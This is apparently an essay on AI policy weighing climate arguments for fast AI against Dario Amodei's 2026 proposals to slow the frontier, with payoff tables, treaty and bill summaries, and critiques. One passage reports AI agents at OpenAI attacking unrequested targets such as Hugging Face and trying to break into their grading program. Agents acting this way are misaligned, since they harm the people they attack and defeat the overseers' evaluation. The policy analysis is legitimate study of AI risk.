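The extra emissions cost 0.009°C. If catastrophe is left out, speed wins by 0.016°C. But the extra risk of catastrophe costs

0.01 × 10°C = 0.1°C,

and restraint then wins by 0.084°C. The next table changes one input at a time and shows where the choice reverses.

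| Input changed | Without catastrophe risk, restraint wins if it is | With catastrophe risk, speed wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of superintelligence by 2040 | Below 7 points | Above 87 points |
| Chance of delivering in time | Below 9% | No possible value |
| Warming avoided | Below 0.18°C | Above 2.2°C |
| Extra emissions | Above 56 Gt | No possible value |
| Extra chance of catastrophe | Not counted | Below 0.16 points |
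| Severity of catastrophe | Not counted | Below 1.6°C of warming |

The choice depends most on how much betting on AI adds to the risk of catastrophe. An added risk of only about 1 in 600 is enough to reverse the choice, and anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than 10°C of warming would set the limit lower. Even if a superintelligence were certain to provide the climate benefit, that benefit would not make up for one extra percentage point of risk.

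However, speed could lower the risk if restraint would let a less careful rival take the lead, and the choice would then reverse again. The example also leaves out AI's other benefits, such as new medicines. These might justify speed, but for reasons other than the climate.

The example can also test the option of requiring clean power. Suppose this delayed superintelligence by six months. One year's delay costs at most 0.02°C of warming, so with a 25 percent chance of a solution, the expected cost of six months is

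0.5 × 0.02°C × 0.25 = 0.0025°C.

Clean power would avoid up to 0.009°C of warming, more than three times as much. On these numbers, fast AI on clean power is better for the climate than fast AI on gas, even if waiting for grid connections slows it a little.

### Why a short timeline does not justify haste

People who expect superintelligence soon often take this as a reason to hurry. Yet the benefit of haste depends on how much sooner superintelligence arrives because of it. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2040 is 95 percent with haste and 90 percent with restraint. The expected benefit falls to

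0.05 × 0.25 × 0.5°C = 0.006°C,

which is less than the 0.009°C from the extra emissions. Restraint wins even without any risk of catastrophe, because a solution that is coming anyway gains little from haste.

A fixed deadline is unfair to Schmidt in one way, because it ignores that a solution in 2032 would help more than the same solution in 2036. Counting the years saved avoids this problem. With a 25 percent chance of success, each year saved prevents at most about 0.005°C of expected warming, so moving faster would have to bring superintelligence forward by nearly two years to offset the extra emissions.

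A short timeline is also a poor reason to speed up superintelligence, though it is a reason to prepare for it, because speeding it up can't save more years than remain. According to *Eric Schmidt*, RAISE Summit's conference page about one of his speeches, many AI builders expect the world to transform in about three years, while Schmidt expects it to take about six. If the builders are right, speeding up superintelligence would save less than three years. If superintelligence is twenty years away, extra effort could bring it forward by much more, but superintelligence would then arrive late for the climate.

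### Which problems can wait for a superintelligence

Schmidt's bet leaves a problem to a future AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss when this is reasonable, assuming the superintelligence is aligned, meaning it does what people want. They give the manual search for new drugs as an example of a task that can wait. If AI will soon search much better, extra effort today helps only until then, and AI's later results will far exceed what that effort produced.

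MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons not to wait for superintelligence. The harm may come before superintelligence does. The chance to act may close early, for instance because treaties and institutions take years to build. And preparing now may let superintelligence help sooner or make its help more useful. They do not apply the test to climate change, so applying it here goes beyond their paper.

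Climate harm would come before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2035, nine more years at present emissions would already have added about 0.18°C of warming. Earlier emissions cuts would still be valuable after it arrived, unlike a slow search for drugs, because every tonne avoided means less warming in the meantime and less to remove later.

If a superintelligence made carbon removal almost free, a tonne of emissions avoided at great expense in 2027 might look like a waste of money. But if there is a 25 percent chance of this, the expected value of avoiding a tonne today falls by less than a quarter, because a tonne emitted now would still cause harm until somebody removed it. This may rule out a few of the most expensive cuts, but not a general policy of cutting emissions.

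Some opportunities to act also end early. Ice sheets may pass a point of no return, and a gas plant that opens in 2028 could run into the 2050s. Schmidt told Congress that new power transmission takes 18 years on average. If planners waited until 2035 for a superintelligence's advice, a typical line would open in 2053, after emissions should have reached net zero. A superintelligence might shorten the planning, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would dramatically speed up negotiating treaties and new institutions.

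They also point out that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold the power that AI brings. Rules for reflecting sunlight could be one such agreement. Countries might accept joint control today, when none can be sure of having the best climate models and aircraft. A country that later had both would have less reason to share the decision.

Preparation could also let AI help sooner, without requiring faster progress towards superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting good data, writing well-defined questions for AI and removing rules that stop officials from using it. For the climate, this could mean publishing the results of failed battery experiments, measuring how filter materials behave in damp air and building laboratories that can test AI's suggestions.

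Most of the climate problem therefore cannot wait. The part most like drug discovery is the slow search for battery materials and catalysts. A government confident of superintelligence by 2030 could reasonably move some money from that search to testing, power lines and factories. If it was wrong about the date, it would lose some research but still have the power lines.

### The best defence of Schmidt

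Data centres directly cause so little warming that, in the example, Schmidt's case for moving fast on AI holds even if the chance of a climate solution is only 10 percent, provided there is no risk of catastrophe. Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an opinion article by an investor, supports his position and urges climate technology companies to welcome AI.

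A defender of Schmidt's case can also distinguish energy limits from safety rules. Capping electricity is a crude way to make AI safer, because it restricts wind forecasting and drug research along with the most dangerous systems. Rules about testing and security address the danger more directly. Schmidt told Congress that it would probably be good for the government to know what AI companies are doing, so he accepts some oversight.

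This defence works against a proposal to limit AI's electricity use solely to protect the climate. Clean power rules would cut most of the same emissions and slow research less, and governments can adopt them while cutting emissions everywhere else. But this version of the bet no longer depends on the claim that the climate goals will be missed, and it doesn't address the argument for slowing AI down because the systems themselves may be dangerous.

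## Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down, and the case for racing

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI keeps improving on its present trend for another year or two, the result will probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In September he asked the whole industry to slow down. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also thinks that few things matter as much as AI, but he wants the United States to win a race for it. Eric Schmidt, who expects superintelligence within a decade, wants the same. A short timeline makes it urgent to choose between slowing down and racing, but doesn't determine which is better. Amodei worries most about losing control of AI, while Bessent worries most about China getting ahead.

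### The September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which supports his claim.

The second reason is an incident at OpenAI. A large group of the company's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

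Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not explain how he arrived at those figures. The incident is good evidence that agents can go wrong together, but much weaker evidence of how soon they could do damage on that scale.

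He proposes three steps:

1. Every company at the frontier gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
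3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Amodei had opposed a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, on the grounds that nobody could have used the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

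That does not fully explain his change of mind. In January 2026, when models could already act as agents, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. They might still do so, and much of his new plan is meant to address that risk.

According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the proposal within a day. Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slower development.

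### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
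2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
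5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the fifth principle, a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the fourth principle. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may use a new model for safety work but not to make future models more capable.

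An invented example shows how much the length matters. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Without a wait, the company does 120 × 1.5 = 180 old-model days of research per cycle. With a 14-day wait it does

14 + 106 × 1.5 = 173,

which is 4 percent less. A 60-day wait costs 17 percent and a 90-day wait 25 percent. Anthropic's own wait is therefore more of a trial than a brake. Its other measures probably cost more. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

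Amodei still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The case for racing

If AI will cure diseases, any delay will mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Amodei also takes the argument seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

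The numbers are large. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would cost about 21 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive, so a one-year delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

21 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should therefore want to hurry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If most of that risk is extinction, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only a fortieth of the risk. The calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for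 caution. It also assumes that the delay would reduce the risk, which it might not if a less careful developer used the year to catch up.

Supporters of racing point to the rivalry with China. Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", treats unchallenged technological dominance as a matter of national security. Amodei also fears a Chinese lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he adds, they could give China military dominance over democracies, for example with AI-driven drones.

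Racing could make AI safer by giving the leader time to be cautious later. A country that is two years ahead can stop for a year to fix a dangerous model without losing its lead, which a country only a month ahead cannot do. In a policy paper on two possible outcomes for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States can lock in a commanding lead if it acts soon, mainly by keeping advanced chips from Chinese laboratories and spreading its own AI faster. The weakness of the case for racing is that any leader can use it at any stage to justify continuing, and somebody has to decide when to use the lead to slow down.

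### Why two careful countries might still race

A race can happen even if both sides would prefer to slow down. Suppose two governments score the outcome from 0 (catastrophe) to 100 (safe AI and complete dominance). With equally good AI, each gets 60. A lead adds points for the leader and takes the same number from the other side. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if both pace, 15 percent if one races and 25 percent if both do. A government that races alone for a lead worth 40 points then scores, on average,

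0.85 × (60 + 40) = 85.

The table gives a government's own score for each combination, using these invented numbers.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Score if a lead is worth 5 | Score if a lead is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 57 | 57 |
| Race | Pace | 55 | 85 |
| Pace | Race | 47 | 17 |
| Race | Race | 45 | 45 |

When a lead is worth 5 points, pacing is better whatever the rival does, but the better choice switches to racing at about 7 points. At 40 points, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both sides race and score 45 each, although each would have scored 57 if both had paced.

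A lead seems more valuable to people who believe superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, a country that falls behind can catch up, and a country that breaks an agreement has to live with the consequences for years. But if it is near, and the first country to build it can stop all others from doing so, the last few months decide the outcome. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes many American policymakers and think tanks as believing something close to this. Their belief can lead to a race even if it is wrong. If both governments believe that a lead is worth 40 points when it is really worth 5, each gives up 12 points and gets nothing in return.

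The choice changes again if racing is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 45 percent if one side races and 60 percent if both do, and a lead is still worth 40 points. Racing against a rival that paces now scores 55, slightly less than the 57 from pacing together. But if the rival races, racing scores 24 and pacing only 11. Each government would then pace if it could be sure the other was pacing, so inspections that provide this assurance would be extremely valuable.

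### A treaty, a bill and an accord

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement built around such inspections. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, four times the limit.

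Better algorithms could still make smaller runs dangerous, so the agreement would also ban some research. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits, end America's lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and risk leaking secrets. They also say the political will does not exist yet.

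Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to start with a US ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Reason magazine objects that the bill would cover existing systems. It also reports that Casar now gives priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which is close to Amodei's fourth principle.

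The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the rules binding.

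Washington and Beijing have agreed to alert each other to serious incidents and expect to compare ways of testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

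| Proposal | Effect on speed | Binding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Halts progress towards superintelligence | Yes, with inspections and sanctions | Research proposal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bans superintelligence, pauses advanced AI | Yes, in the United States | Introduced, not law |
| Amodei's five principles | Slows AI that improves AI | Yes, if Congress passes them | Outline, partly followed by Anthropic |
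| White House accord | No reported limit | No | Signed by six companies |
| US–China dialogue | None | No | Under way |

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a strict law before 2029 would need many Republican votes or a change in the administration's position.

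### Karpf on companies that write their own rules

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that AI should slow down, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the AI industry decide how. He believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei's worry was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's November stock market listing.

Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government that can impose ruinous fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. They would not be independent if Anthropic's funders paid them Anthropic's salaries, but if they earned a fifth as much as the lab employees beside them, the good ones would soon apply for jobs at the lab. He expects a failure like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm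 that audited Enron while depending on its fees and missed one of the largest frauds in American history.

METR's visit to Anthropic lends this some support, since Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence behind METR's conclusion.

Karpf himself proposes liability. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay whenever their products hacked a website and if regulators enforced this strictly.

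Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He writes that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages where Amodei says that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. But Amodei says liability alone is not enough. He is right, because liability works worst for the largest disasters. A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody would be alive to bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

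Who would pay the evaluators is still unsettled, but a law could charge the companies a fee and let a regulator hire the evaluators. Karpf also says that all of Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic. That is plausible for rules that Anthropic already follows, but less so for the six-week delay, which gives competitors time to catch up. Investors did not seem worried, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh.

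Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He also thinks that when Anthropic races to stay ahead so that other companies will copy its good practices, it makes them race too.

### If the timelines are inflated

A climate reporter for The New Republic responded to Amodei's June essay by comparing AI companies' policy proposals with the net-zero plans of oil companies. Those plans let the oil companies look responsible while they lobbied against rules they disliked, and most of the plans failed. The reporter thinks Amodei and Altman gain from talk of utopia and extinction because it makes them seem the only people who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the expectation that AGI will arrive soon baseless.

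Long timelines would weaken the case for racing much more than Amodei's case for slowing down. AI agents have already attacked Hugging Face, so testing and incident reports are useful whether or not superintelligence is close. The speed limit would do little harm, because it slows only companies whose AI greatly speeds up their research. But if superintelligence is thirty years away, a few months' lead in 2027 is very unlikely to decide who gets it.

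### Does pacing give away the lead?

Amodei responds to Bessent that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. Parekh reports him saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months and American companies halve their pace while Chinese ones keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and lasts 18 months. In that time, American companies make the progress that would otherwise have taken nine months, so they gain nine months. A gentler or sharper slowdown gives the same result, because the time gained always equals the lead given up.

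A slowdown among democracies alone would therefore gain 6 to 12 months, but Amodei wants "an extra year or two". The rest has to come from slowing China as well, with or without its agreement. He wants to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block its remote use of foreign data centres, protect the secrets of American companies, and prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Chinese companies do rely heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would also slow China's, and the slowdown would gain more than 6 to 12 months.

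These measures make his third step harder, because China has less reason to accept inspections from a country that is trying to cut off its chips. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size and proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification before the next major leap in AI capability.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions what counts as a "lead". China could have worse models and still use AI in more factories and vehicles. Drones require minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as software. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that a Chinese superintelligence would obey the Chinese government.

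Bauschard is most worried that a race could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent. A lead worth 40 points in the payoff table therefore also gives the other side a strong reason to attack the leader.

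### How much of the argument rests on the climate

Amodei barely uses the promise of fixing the climate to justify building AI, though critics often attack AI companies for making it. His September essay opens with economic growth, abundance, cures for disease and a renaissance of democracy. His November list is medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life. Neither includes the climate. In June he named energy and materials science among the fields that AI may speed up, but chose medicine as his example because it will "likely be the source of AI's biggest humanitarian benefits".

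Except for Schmidt, the advocates of racing rely even less on the claim that AI will solve climate change. Bessent's argument is about power. *America's AI Action Plan* rejects "radical climate dogma", which it treats as an obstacle to building power plants for AI, and tells the government's standards agency to remove references to climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Amodei would still want to slow down, and Bessent to win, even if AI could do nothing for the climate.

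Pacing would also add very little warming. Each year of delay would add no more than about 0.02°C, so nine months would add at most 0.015°C. Even the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow existing applications to continue, including much of the AI that already saves energy.
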